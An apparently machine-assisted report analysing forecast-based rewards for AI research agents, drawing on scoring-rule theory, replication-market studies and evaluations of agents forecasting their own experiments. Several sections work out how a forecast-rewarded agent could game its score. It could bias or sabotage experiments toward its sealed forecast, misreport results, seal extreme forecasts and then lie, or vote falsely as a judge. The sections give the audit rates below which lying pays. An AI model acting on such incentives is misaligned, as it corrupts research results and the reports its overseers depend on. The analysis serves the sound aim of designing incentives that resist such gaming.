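A scoring rule can reward honesty only if the stake changes with the forecast. If the stake were the same for every p, the second term would be constant, and the agent's best report would be whatever maximised the first term, regardless of what it believed.

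For any proper rule, the reward if the event occurs minus the reward if it doesn't is G′(p), the slope of the convex curve that gives an honest agent's expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery note that this slope always increases with p if the rule is strictly proper, so the two rewards can be equal at no more than one forecast. For the asymmetric rule above, that forecast is about 0.42.

A convex curve is lowest where its slope is zero, so the one forecast that leaves an agent indifferent to the result is also the one with the lowest expected reward.

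Cancelling the stake directly also fails. A developer could make the reward the same for both outcomes by adding 1 − 2p to the Brier reward whenever the event occurs. The agent would then get 1 − p² whatever happened, so it would seal a forecast of 0 every time. Making the whole reward ten times smaller shrinks the stake by a factor of ten, but it shrinks the penalty for a dishonest forecast just as much.

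### Compared with other ways of paying

Giving the agent a reward of 1 for a positive result and 0 for anything else gives it a stake of 1 in every experiment. At the other extreme, a lab could give a flat reward of 0.8 for any experiment that follows its registered plan. The agent's stake would be 0, and the reward would give it no motive to fabricate a particular result. But the agent would receive the same reward whatever it forecast, so it would have no incentive to work out what is likely to happen.

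The forecast reward lies between the two. It replaces a motive to find positive results with a motive to find predicted ones. The new motive is weaker when the forecast is uncertain. A forecast of 0.7 gives a stake of 0.40, but at a forecast of 0.9 the motive is four fifths as strong as the old one.

The forecast reward still seems better than rewarding positive results, which pushes every experiment in the same direction, so that the literature as a whole exaggerates what works. The forecast reward pushes some experiments towards success and others towards failure. A reader can also use the sealed forecast to calculate which way the agent had a motive to err, and by how much.

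The disadvantage is that the errors would tend to confirm what the agent already believed. If it wrongly thinks that removing duplicates never helps, it gains from results that appear to show this. The errors would also inflate the apparent accuracy of its forecasts, which the scheme is meant to measure.

### If the agent cannot touch the result

The size of an agent's stake in a result matters only in combination with its influence over the experiment. A weather forecaster who has announced a 90% chance of rain has a stake of 0.80 in rain, but this does no harm because the forecaster can't affect the weather.

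People who can influence the result they are betting on sometimes do so. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies traders who hold a yes-or-no contract on an asset's price and then trade the asset just before settlement to move the price that decides the contract. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward sabotage.

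Even an honest forecast can give the forecaster a reason to change what they do. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) imagine a worker who will photograph a place tomorrow. The worker plans to go by day if it's sunny, go by night if it rains, and toss a coin if it's cloudy. Given the weather forecast, a daytime photo is 80% likely, and the worker reports this. The proper scoring rule will then pay the worker 4.85 for a daytime photo and 1.21 for one at night, so if the day turns out cloudy, the worker will earn more by going in the daytime than by tossing a coin.

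The obvious protection is a separate executor that doesn't see the forecasts, as in Kanke's study. Kanke's rerun of the evaluation would expose an invented number, but it used the executor's own code, so it would repeat any bias in how that code measured the result. Kanke relied on auditors to check the code, and they judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, against 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1-Sol. Nothing suggests that the executors were favouring particular results, but the gap suggests that an executor's choices can affect whether an experiment is valid, so an executor with a motive to favour one result could act on it.

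The executor must also receive none of the forecast reward. If a developer trains one model in both roles and rewards both copies for the forecast's accuracy, the executor benefits as much as the forecaster when the result matches the forecast. Hiding the forecast from the executor is only a partial fix in this case, because a copy of the same model can often guess it.

### A separate bonus for positive results

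A lab presumably wants its agents to find things that work, as well as to know what will happen. Suppose it adds a bonus b whenever the registered event occurs. An agent that believes q and seals p then expects

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) + bq.

The bonus term doesn't contain p, so the best forecast is still p = q. This is a general property of scoring rules. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* treats two rules as equivalent if one is a multiple of the other plus a function of the outcome alone, because the same forecast is best under both. Oka and colleagues prove a similar result for their workers, who may have their own reasons to prefer day or night but earn the most by stating the true probabilities of whatever plan they settle on.

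This bonus depends only on which result occurs, so it does not shift the agent's best report. The reviewers' preference for confident proposals in the earlier example did shift it, because that bonus depended on what the agent said.

With the bonus, the agent still does best by forecasting honestly, but it is not generally neutral about the result. Its stake in a positive result becomes 2p − 1 + b. With a bonus of 0.6, an agent that has sealed a forecast of 0.2 is indifferent to the result, while one that has sealed 0.7 has a stake of 1, as large as if the lab rewarded positive results instead of forecasts. A bonus of 1 makes the stake 2p, which is never negative, so the agent has no reason to make an experiment fail deliberately.

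The bonus also changes which hypotheses the agent would prefer to test. With b = 1, an honest agent expects a reward of 1 + q², which is 1.04 for an event with a 0.2 chance and 1.64 for one with a 0.8 chance. A developer can adjust how strongly the agent prefers success by changing the size of the bonus, but at nearly every forecast the agent will still prefer one result to the other.

### When the agent reports its own outcome

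An agent that can misreport the result can raise its reward without influencing the experiment. If the less rewarding result occurs, lying about it gains the agent its stake, which is the difference between its rewards for the two results. Suppose it has sealed a forecast of 0.7 that accuracy will rise. If accuracy doesn't rise, it gets 0.51 for reporting that truthfully and 0.91 for claiming a rise. If it has sealed 0.2 and accuracy does rise, it gets 0.36 for the truth and 0.96 for reporting a failure. In the second case the agent would be hiding a real discovery, which an agent rewarded for positive results would have no reason to do.

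Suppose the lab catches a fraction d of false reports and gives no reward for them. After sealing a forecast of 0.7, an agent that gets an unfavourable result earns 0.51 by reporting it truthfully and an average of 0.91(1 − d) by lying. It therefore gains from lying if the lab catches fewer than about 44% of false reports.

But an agent that plans to lie will not seal 0.7 to begin with. It will seal 1, then report that the event occurred whatever happens. If the true probability is q, this plan earns 1 − (1 − q)d on average, compared with 1 − q(1 − q) for complete honesty, so it pays whenever d is less than q. For an event with a 0.7 chance, the lab must therefore catch at least 70% of false reports. (For an improbable event, the agent would seal 0 and always report a failure, so the lab must catch a fraction of at least 1 − q.)

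If an agent is rewarded only for positive results, it gets nothing for honestly reporting a failed experiment, so it can expect to gain by lying unless the lab catches every lie or penalizes the ones it catches. Rewarding accurate forecasts makes honesty easier to enforce, but only because the agent can then earn a reward for honestly reporting a failure, and would lose that reward if caught lying.

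Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, study the same conflict of interest in betting markets where the arbiters who vote on what happened may also have placed bets. Their design pays each bet according to the share of arbiters who say the event occurred, so with ten arbiters, one vote can change the value of a $1 contract by at most 10 cents. They also cap how much an arbiter can bet and suggest assigning arbiters only after betting closes.

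Finally, they pay each arbiter for agreeing with another arbiter chosen at random, and pay more for agreement on the answer that the market thought less likely. This can give arbiters only a weak incentive to be honest. In their example, a market gives a candidate an 89% chance of leading in the polls, but one arbiter in ten reads only news sources that always report the opposite. An arbiter who finds that the candidate is leading can expect 0.099 for saying so and 0.089 for denying it, so an arbiter with a moderate bet against the candidate would gain more by lying. They reduce this problem by adjusting the payments so that arbiters gain the same amount from honesty whichever answer they find.

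A lab could similarly set x to the share of judges who say that the registered event occurred. This protects the forecast reward less well than it protects a contract, because equal changes in x don't change the Brier loss by equal amounts. Suppose an agent has sealed a forecast of 0.9 and is one of three judges, and the other two correctly say that the event did not occur. If the agent votes falsely, x rises from 0 to 1/3 and the agent's reward rises from 0.19 to 0.68. As the only judge, it could raise its reward to 0.99. It's simpler to keep the agent off the panel.

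### When the result is a number

With a numerical forecast, the agent's reward is higher when the result is closer to its prediction. Suppose it forecasts that removing duplicates will raise accuracy by m points, accuracy rises by y points, and its reward is −(y − m)². If it forecast a rise of 1 point, it gets 0 when accuracy rises by 1 point and −4 when accuracy rises by 3, the same reward it would get if accuracy fell by 1.

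*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyses this problem for a manager who forecasts how long a task will take and a worker who does it. If the manager's score is quadratic, as here, the two can raise their total score by agreeing on a late date and having the worker slow down to meet it exactly. The worker can also finish early and pretend the task isn't done.

Their solution is to add a term that depends only on the actual completion time, chosen so that finishing sooner always earns a higher reward. Like the bonus for positive results, this term leaves honest forecasts optimal. In the duplicates example, adding y² turns the reward into 2my − m². An agent that has forecast a gain of 1 point now gets a reward of 1 if the gain is 1 point and 5 if it is 3 points. The reward changes by 2m for each additional point of accuracy, so an agent that has forecast a fall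 would still get a higher reward from a larger fall. Also adding k × y, with k large enough, makes the agent prefer higher accuracy whatever it has forecast. The slope is then 2m + k, which depends on the forecast, so no choice of k would make the agent indifferent to the result after every forecast.

An interval forecast makes an agent indifferent between some results. *Predictive Credit* (2026) uses the interval score for research agents' forecasts of numerical changes in experiments. If an agent gives an 80% range of −0.5 to 2.5 points, its penalty is 3 for every result inside the range, so it has no reason to prefer a gain of 2 to a gain of 0. Outside the range, the penalty rises by 1 for each further tenth of a point, so the agent has a strong reason to prefer results closer to the range.

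The formula for yes-or-no events also applies when the agent forecasts a whole distribution and the lab scores it with the continuous ranked probability score. If F is the probability that the agent gave to results no higher than the one observed, its loss changes at a rate of 2F − 1 as the result rises. This rate is negative below the median of the forecast, zero at the median, where F = 0.5, and positive above it, so the agent has an incentive for the result to land on its median. With a normal forecast centred on a gain of 1 point, a gain of 3 points gives the agent the same loss as a fall of 1 point.

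## How well scientists forecast experiments

Most evidence that experimental results are partly foreseeable comes from the social sciences, where researchers have collected forecasts of each other's results since about 2012. The forecasters usually beat chance by a modest margin, but they tend to expect more successes, or larger effects, than the experiments produce.

### Betting on replications

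Many of the forecasts concern replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment, often with more participants, to see whether they get the same result. Replication markets apply Hanson's idea futures to these attempts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Someone who gives the replication a 70% chance expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above it, so trading moves the price towards the traders' collective estimate of that chance.

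With only a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller. The usual solution is a market maker, a program that will always trade and that raises its price with every contract it sells. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, give the formula. After s net sales,

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

where b sets how slowly the price moves. Suppose b is 50, as in their markets, and a trader buys until the price has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. That takes about 42 contracts and costs $25.54. The trader ends up $16.82 ahead if the replication succeeds, which is 50 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.5), and $25.54 behind if it fails, which is 50 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.5). Either way, the trader earns b times the log score of the new price minus the log score of the old one. The market is a log scoring rule in disguise, with the previous price as the baseline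 forecast.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects that used prediction markets, covering 103 published findings. The participants, mostly academics, first estimated in a survey the probability that each finding would replicate, and then traded for up to two weeks. They could read the original papers and the replication plans. Three of the projects counted a replication as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The fourth, Many Labs 2, had very large samples and set a stricter threshold.

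| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Economics journals | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

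Here a price of 0.5 or more counts as a forecast of success. By that standard the markets were right about 75 of the 103 findings and the average survey answer about 68, a difference that could be luck. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for the market prices and 0.56 for the surveys. Low prices were the more reliable signal. The markets gave 31 findings less than an even chance, and only 3 of those replicated, whereas 25 of the other 72 failed. (Some of these failures may be the replication's fault, since the two earliest projects had samples that could miss a real but smaller effect.)

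Being right 73% of the time earns only a modest forecast reward. The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply a Brier loss of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, which gives rewards of about 0.81 and 0.79. Someone who says 0.5 every time would get 0.75. Optimism explains part of the markets' loss, because their average price was 0.63 and only 49% of the findings replicated.

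The first of the four projects shows how much a hit rate depends on the questions. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate, in which each trader was given $100 to bet with. Of the 41 replications that finished in time, 16 succeeded. The market was right about 29, or 71%. Even if every price had equalled the true probability, the market would have been expected to get 69% right, since a contract priced at 60 cents should fail 40% of the time.

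The survey in the same project was right about 23 of 40 studies. When the researchers gave more weight to people who rated themselves as experts on a study's topic, it was right about 20, the number expected from tossing a coin.

A later market did less well. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran two rounds of trading, in 2019 and 2020, on classic findings about social behaviour and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications, often with early-career researchers who later checked the analyses. Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while the average forecast was 70% in the market and 65% in the survey. Forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.43 in the market (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 in the survey, where the interval included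 zero. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

The largest collection of replication forecasts comes from SCORE, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA funded and that published its main results in 2026. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, made by two methods. One was a market with paid surveys. In the other, small groups discussed each paper, and a formula combined their judgements. Only 37 high-powered replications were available to check the forecasts. The market forecast 73% of them correctly and the discussion groups 68%, taking the median across several ways of scoring. For both methods, a finding that replicated had about a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one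 that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results agree fairly well with the wider literature. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collected 104 papers that contain forecasts of research results, and found that replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.54 with market prices and 0.47 with surveys. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.48 for surveys in a project that used a market to decide which studies to replicate.

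### Whether a rule of thumb does as well

Anyone can look up the p-value of each original paper in these markets, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. A smaller p-value means stronger evidence. If the p-value alone predicts replication as well as a market of scientists does, the scientists' expertise adds little.

Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* makes this objection to Dreber and colleagues. It splits their market into its two rounds and finds that traders were right about 20 of 22 studies in the first but only 10 of 19 in the second. Most of the replications failed, so someone who always bet on failure would have been right about 63% of the studies, and with so few studies the market's 71% is not a statistically significant improvement. Someone who predicted success when the original p-value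 was below 0.005, and failure otherwise, would also have been right about 63%.

Across the 103 findings in the pooled data, always predicting failure would have been right only about half the time. Gordon and colleagues report that 74% of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28% of the rest. Those rates imply 46 findings in the first group, of which 34 replicated, and 57 in the second, of which 41 failed. Predicting replication for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right for 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets.

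Counting hits discards most of the information in a probability, because prices of 0.51 and 0.95 both count as forecasts of success. The p-value category has a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for market prices. If an analyst uses a straight-line fit to adjust each set of forecasts to the 103 known outcomes, the Brier loss is about 0.17 for the market prices, 0.20 for the p-value rule and 0.25 for always forecasting the overall replication rate. The rule therefore achieves about three fifths of the market's improvement over that baseline. The traders, who could also see the p-values, apparently knew something more, but a finer statistical rule might close some of the gap.

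A commenter on the Replication Index critique points out that markets, unlike a rule of always betting on failure, can distinguish between studies. But the commenter, who seems to have worked on SCORE's market, also reports that in early results the starting prices, which were based on p-values, did as well as the traders or better. Crowds, p-values and crude models of a paper's wording all reached about 70%, apparently using different information, and combining them had not helped.

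Other evidence suggests that the p-value accounts for much of forecasters' accuracy. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 findings would replicate and were right 59% of the time. Participants who also learned how strong the original evidence was got 67% right, about the same as the academics in Gordon and colleagues' surveys. SCORE commissioned three automated methods for the same task, but none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

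This is consistent with the premise that results are partly foreseeable, because the original study's p-value is available before the replication. But an agent trained on replication forecasts could earn most of the available reward by relying on the p-value alone, while learning very little about why some findings hold up.

The cue is also available only when somebody has already run the experiment. Dreber and colleagues estimated from their market prices that the typical hypothesis in their sample had a 9% chance of being true before its first test and 56% after it, so much of what the traders knew came from that test. A research agent testing whether removing duplicate documents helps will often have no earlier run of the same experiment to consult.

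### Experiments that nobody has run before

Forecasts of new experiments are closer to an agent's situation. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had academic experts forecast the average effort of online workers under each of 15 treatments. The workers' task was to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some treatments changed the pay for each point, and others relied on psychological motives, such as earning money for charity or hearing how other people had done.

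The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. An expert's citations, academic rank, field and experience with such experiments did not predict accuracy. As a group, the experts were better than non-experts at forecasting how much effort each treatment would produce, but no better at ranking the treatments.

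Experts can also be badly wrong about the size and order of effects. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets to see how many people would return them. Economists expected people to return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with about $13 and 66% of those with about $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were right about the fullest wallets but missed the main finding, that people returned wallets more often when there was more money in them.

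Viganola and colleagues ran the market that looks most like a test of the premise. It covered 22 hypotheses about a large online game, funded by DARPA to test rival theories of what makes groups innovate. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under a specified alternative. Participants forecast whether each hypothesis would be supported and how large each effect would be. Neither the market nor the survey performed well.

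This failure is weak evidence, because only 39 people traded and there were only 22 hypotheses. If prices had the same correlation with outcomes as in the replication markets, a sample of that size would show at least suggestive evidence of it only 83% of the time. Viganola and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which a paid survey forecast the effect sizes of new studies, with a correlation of 0.71 between forecast and observed effects. People can evidently forecast the results of at least some new experiments. The criterion in the game may have been especially hard to judge, since it depended on technical assumptions about the alternatives as well as on what the players did.

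Forecasts have been less accurate for megastudies, which test many treatments at once on one population. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges, including academics and practitioners, could not predict which programmes would work best. One likely reason is that all the programmes were serious attempts to solve the same problem, so their true effects were fairly similar. DellaVigna and Pope's treatments differed more, and some of their effects, such as the effect of paying more for points, were easy to foresee.

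Nicholas Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large randomised experiments, on subjects from psychotherapy to COVID-19 vaccination. When two policies had effects on the same outcome, 65% of individual experts correctly identified the better one, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and invite others to forecast the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects, posted from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of them had results by the time of the analysis. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and experts in a study's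 field were no more accurate than academics in other fields.

Some people were consistently better than others across studies, which suggests a general skill at forecasting experiments. A paid panel of regular forecasters was more accurate than other users, but practice may not be the reason. People who came back repeatedly without being on the panel were not generally more accurate, so the panel may have attracted or selected better forecasters.

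Forecasters who said they were more confident tended to be less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that most earlier work had found otherwise, as DellaVigna and Pope did in 2018, and attributes the new result to a set of overconfident forecasters. A lab deciding which of its agents to trust should probably look at their past scores before asking how confident they are.

When forecasters are known to be optimistic, their forecasts are easy to correct. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good track records. Researchers can then use the corrected forecasts to decide how many participants a study needs. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who relies on a forecast twice as large as the real effect will recruit about a quarter of the participants needed.

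Experiments may be easier to forecast than events in the wider world, because an experiment changes one thing and holds most others fixed. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends in areas such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models like the historical mean.

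### Researchers forecasting their own studies

A research agent forecasts experiments that it has chosen and often runs, so the most relevant human forecasts are scientists' forecasts of their own work. These are scarce, and replication markets usually exclude people with inside knowledge. Dreber and colleagues barred people from betting on replications they were helping to carry out, and Chandrashekar and colleagues excluded the whole replication team.

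Clinical trials are the main exception. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues surveyed the scientists in charge of recently registered trials. They asked for the probability of a positive main result, of recruiting enough patients and of finishing on time. About one in six scientists replied, 740 in all. Once results came in, the researchers scored the forecasts by Brier loss.

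The investigators' average loss on the main result was 0.25, the same as they would have got by answering 50% every time. They did worse on recruitment, with a loss of 0.38, and worse still on timing, with 0.52. A forecaster who gave a 72% chance to each of a long series of events, none of which happened, would also average 0.52. Investigators have the most control over recruitment and timing, so being able to influence an event evidently doesn't make a person good at forecasting it.

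The investigators' forecasts were somewhat informative despite the score of 0.25. A trial with a positive main result had about a 76% chance of having received a higher forecast than one without, the same figure as for SCORE's forecasters. In Murphy's decomposition, the investigators' forecasts had some resolution, but overconfidence about success made their reliability poor enough to cancel the benefit. Poor reliability is easier to correct than poor resolution.

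Vanity and the need to attract funding may explain the optimism, but choosing the most promising idea can make a forecaster too optimistic even without them. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each with a 30% chance of success, and estimates each chance with random errors of about 10 percentage points. If the researcher tests the idea with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 45% on average, though the real chance is still 30%. The estimates are unbiased across all ten ideas, but picking the highest one favours overestimates. An agent that used its own forecasts to choose experiments would have the same problem, unless it learned from its scores to lower its forecasts for the ideas it chose.

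Skill at choosing experiments can also be mistaken for skill at forecasting or running them. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* notes that replications by experts succeed more often, but mainly because experts choose studies that are more likely to replicate.

### From scientists to research agents

Scientists can predict the results of experiments to some extent, which supports a weak form of the premise. On replications, their foresight is enough to raise the forecast reward from 0.75 to around 0.8. There is no comparable figure for new experiments, where forecasts ranged from close agreement with the results in DellaVigna and Pope's study to failure in the DARPA market. Machine-learning experiments could be easier or harder to forecast than these. An agent can often make a small trial run first, which few social scientists can do, but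 the variants it compares may be as similar to one another as the 54 gym programmes.

The best human forecasts also combine many people's judgments. A market price in Dreber and colleagues' project reflected the trades of about 27 people, and in the key-pressing experiment the average of the experts' forecasts beat nearly every individual expert's. An agent working alone will probably do only as well as one of those individuals, at least until it has had more practice than they had. Running 27 copies of it would not reproduce the benefit of a crowd, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

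Agents could well get more practice at forecasting experiments than people do. The traders studied by Chandrashekar and colleagues finished betting in 2019 and 2020 and were paid in 2020 and 2021, for at most 28 forecasts each. An agent that runs small computing experiments can learn the outcome of a forecast within hours, and a developer can train it on thousands of forecasts. Humans have hardly ever had such feedback on experiments, so their performance is probably a poor guide to how accurate forecasts can get.

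The incentives differ even more. Viganola and colleagues paid for survey forecasts with the same quadratic reward that the proposal would use, multiplied by $100, but they paid only one randomly drawn participant for one randomly drawn hypothesis. At least 39 people were in the draw, so adding 10 percentage points to every probability would have cost a participant less than 3 cents on average. Participants therefore had almost no financial reason to think carefully or to cheat. For an agent in training, the forecast score could be the whole reward, which would create a far stronger incentive both to learn and to game the score.

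These forecasters had little opportunity to game their scores. Other people chose the questions, so no forecaster could score better by proposing an experiment with an obvious result. Other people also ran the studies. Evans and colleagues required this of the papers they collected and excluded any paper in which collecting the forecasts could have affected the results. Their 104 papers therefore include no forecaster who could make a prediction come true.

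## How well AI agents forecast their own experiments

AI agents' forecasts of their own experiments are more accurate than a simple base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that reads only the plan. Most of the evidence dates from 2026. In Kanke's study, which is the closest to the proposal, agents gave sealed forecasts for experiments they had proposed. Other studies cover narrower questions, such as how much a code change will raise a score or whether an agent will complete a programming task.

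Agents seldom make complete predictions about their experiments unless asked. In a controlled study, *Predictive Credit* reports that agents named a direction of change in 52 of 60 cases without being asked, but gave the size of the change in only one and a complete prediction in none. When asked, they gave a complete prediction in 59 cases. Asking did not make them more accurate about direction. They were right in 31 of the 52 unprompted cases and 34 of the 59 prompted ones, and neither rate is clearly better than chance. Their numerical forecasts were more informative and had a correlation of 0.50 with the outcomes.

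### Forecasts of self-proposed experiments

In Kanke's study, each of the six models worked on each of the seven papers twice. The first time it was a single researcher. The second time it was a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts and a fourth merged them into a final list. Each list had five experiments. (One model refused one paper, which is why there were 415 experiments and not 420.)

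The agent first registered its five events. It gave each one a probability only after it had lost access to its tools and could no longer change the events. It had been told that an experiment is useful only if the outcome isn't obvious in advance. The executor had one GPU for at most 45 minutes and could use only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the experiments were small first tests. Each one cost about $3 to $5, including the agent's work.

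The agents' average Brier loss was 0.192, which corresponds to a reward of 0.808. Kanke's base-rate forecaster, which gave every experiment a probability equal to the share of events that had occurred on the other six papers, had a loss of 0.240. The human replication markets also had a loss of about 0.19, but their questions were so different that the two results are hardly comparable.

| Proposing model | Events that occurred | Loss from always forecasting that rate | Agent's own loss | Loss of a fresh copy |
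|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.16 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.21 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.21 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.189 | 0.214 |
| All | 37% | 0.23 | 0.192 | 0.198 |

The third column, calculated from the event rates, is the lowest loss possible when all of a model's experiments are given the same probability. Raw losses are a poor way to rank the models. GPT-6 Astra had by far the lowest loss, but mostly because its events rarely occurred. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on the constant forecast slightly more than Astra did (0.05 against 0.04). GPT-6 Luna would have done better by forecasting 29% every time, and no worse by forecasting 50%.

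A forecaster that knew only each model's event rate would have had a loss of about 0.22. The agents' loss was lower, at 0.192, so they could tell to some extent which of their own experiments would produce the event. The proposal depends on this kind of foresight, but the agents don't have much of it yet.

### Whether designing an experiment helps to forecast it

Kanke tested whether the agent that designed an experiment forecasts it better than an outsider. One would expect it to, because it has searched the literature, read the code and thought about why the idea might fail. Kanke gave a fresh copy of the same model only the paper and the five registrations, and asked it for the same forecasts.

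The agents' loss was 0.006 lower than the fresh copies', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher. So Kanke found no clear advantage, but the interval doesn't rule out a useful one. If an outsider's forecasts are calibrated, private knowledge that typically moves the right probability by d lowers the expected loss by d². A reduction of 0.021 would therefore mean that the agents' private knowledge typically moved the right probability by about 14 percentage points.

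The design may also have hidden an advantage that agents have over other readers in forecasting their own experiments. Each registration had to be detailed enough for an executor that knew nothing else about the plan, so the agent may have written down most of what it knew. The agents also could not run anything before they forecast, and an agent that had already tried its idea on a small model would know something that a reader of the plan does not.

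Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim that the reward would teach an agent to understand what it studies. An agent would learn about a subject by searching the literature and reading code, and in this case doing so made no measurable difference to its forecasts.

The best forecasts came from fresh copies of the models rather than from the agents that proposed the experiments. Kanke asked fresh copies of all six models to forecast every experiment. Their individual losses ranged from 0.179 to 0.216. The average of their six probabilities had a loss of 0.179, which beat the typical copy but only equalled the best one, GPT-6 Astra. On GPT-6 Luna's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.170, compared with 0.251 for Luna itself. A lab that only wants accurate forecasts therefore has no particular reason to ask the agent that proposed the experiment.

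Kanke also had the agents rank their five experiments by how much each was worth pursuing. The registered event occurred for 47% of their first choices and 29% of their last choices, so the agents tended to favour experiments in which that event was likely. Their first choice was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well as using the agent's ranking.

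### Where the agent sets the threshold

Suppose removing duplicate documents raises accuracy by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.2. Given this result, the event an agent registered occurs if it was "accuracy rises by at least 1 point" but not if it was "the lower end of the confidence interval is at least 1 point".

Kanke's agents differed sharply in which kind of event they chose. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used a bound of a confidence interval in 122 of their 140 registrations. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 5 of 135, and mostly used a plain threshold. Among the experiments that the auditors judged sound, the event occurred like this:

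| Form of the registered event | Sound experiments | Event occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | 213 | 45% |
| Bound of a confidence interval | 125 | 22% |
| Several conditions or a prerequisite | 31 | 35% |

The form of the event probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Astra and Sol also proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper, and the events in those experiments occurred less often. But the earlier case, in which four agents tested one hypothesis with thresholds of 5 and 8 points, shows that the threshold alone can decide the outcome.

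Event rates are also a poor measure of how informative experiments are. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had almost the same event rate, 30% and 29%, and the auditors found their experiments sound equally often. But the reviewers found the evidence informative in 74% of Sol's sound experiments and 38% of Luna's. Many of Sol's experiments gave clear evidence about the hypothesis even when they missed their threshold. Luna's often ran as planned but did not settle the question.

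### Predicting the size of a change

A yes-or-no forecast shows whether the forecaster expected a result to pass a threshold, but not whether it knew how large the result would be. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could predict how large a result would be, using 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight machine-learning competitions.

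Each task began with a working solution of middling quality. A model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new solutions, and implemented all twelve. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for all eight tasks. In one example, Fable added a second model to a text classifier and averaged the two models' predictions, which cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361.

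Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. To compare tasks with different units, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, which ranges from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

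| Predicting model | R² | Direction correct | Slope of predictions against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

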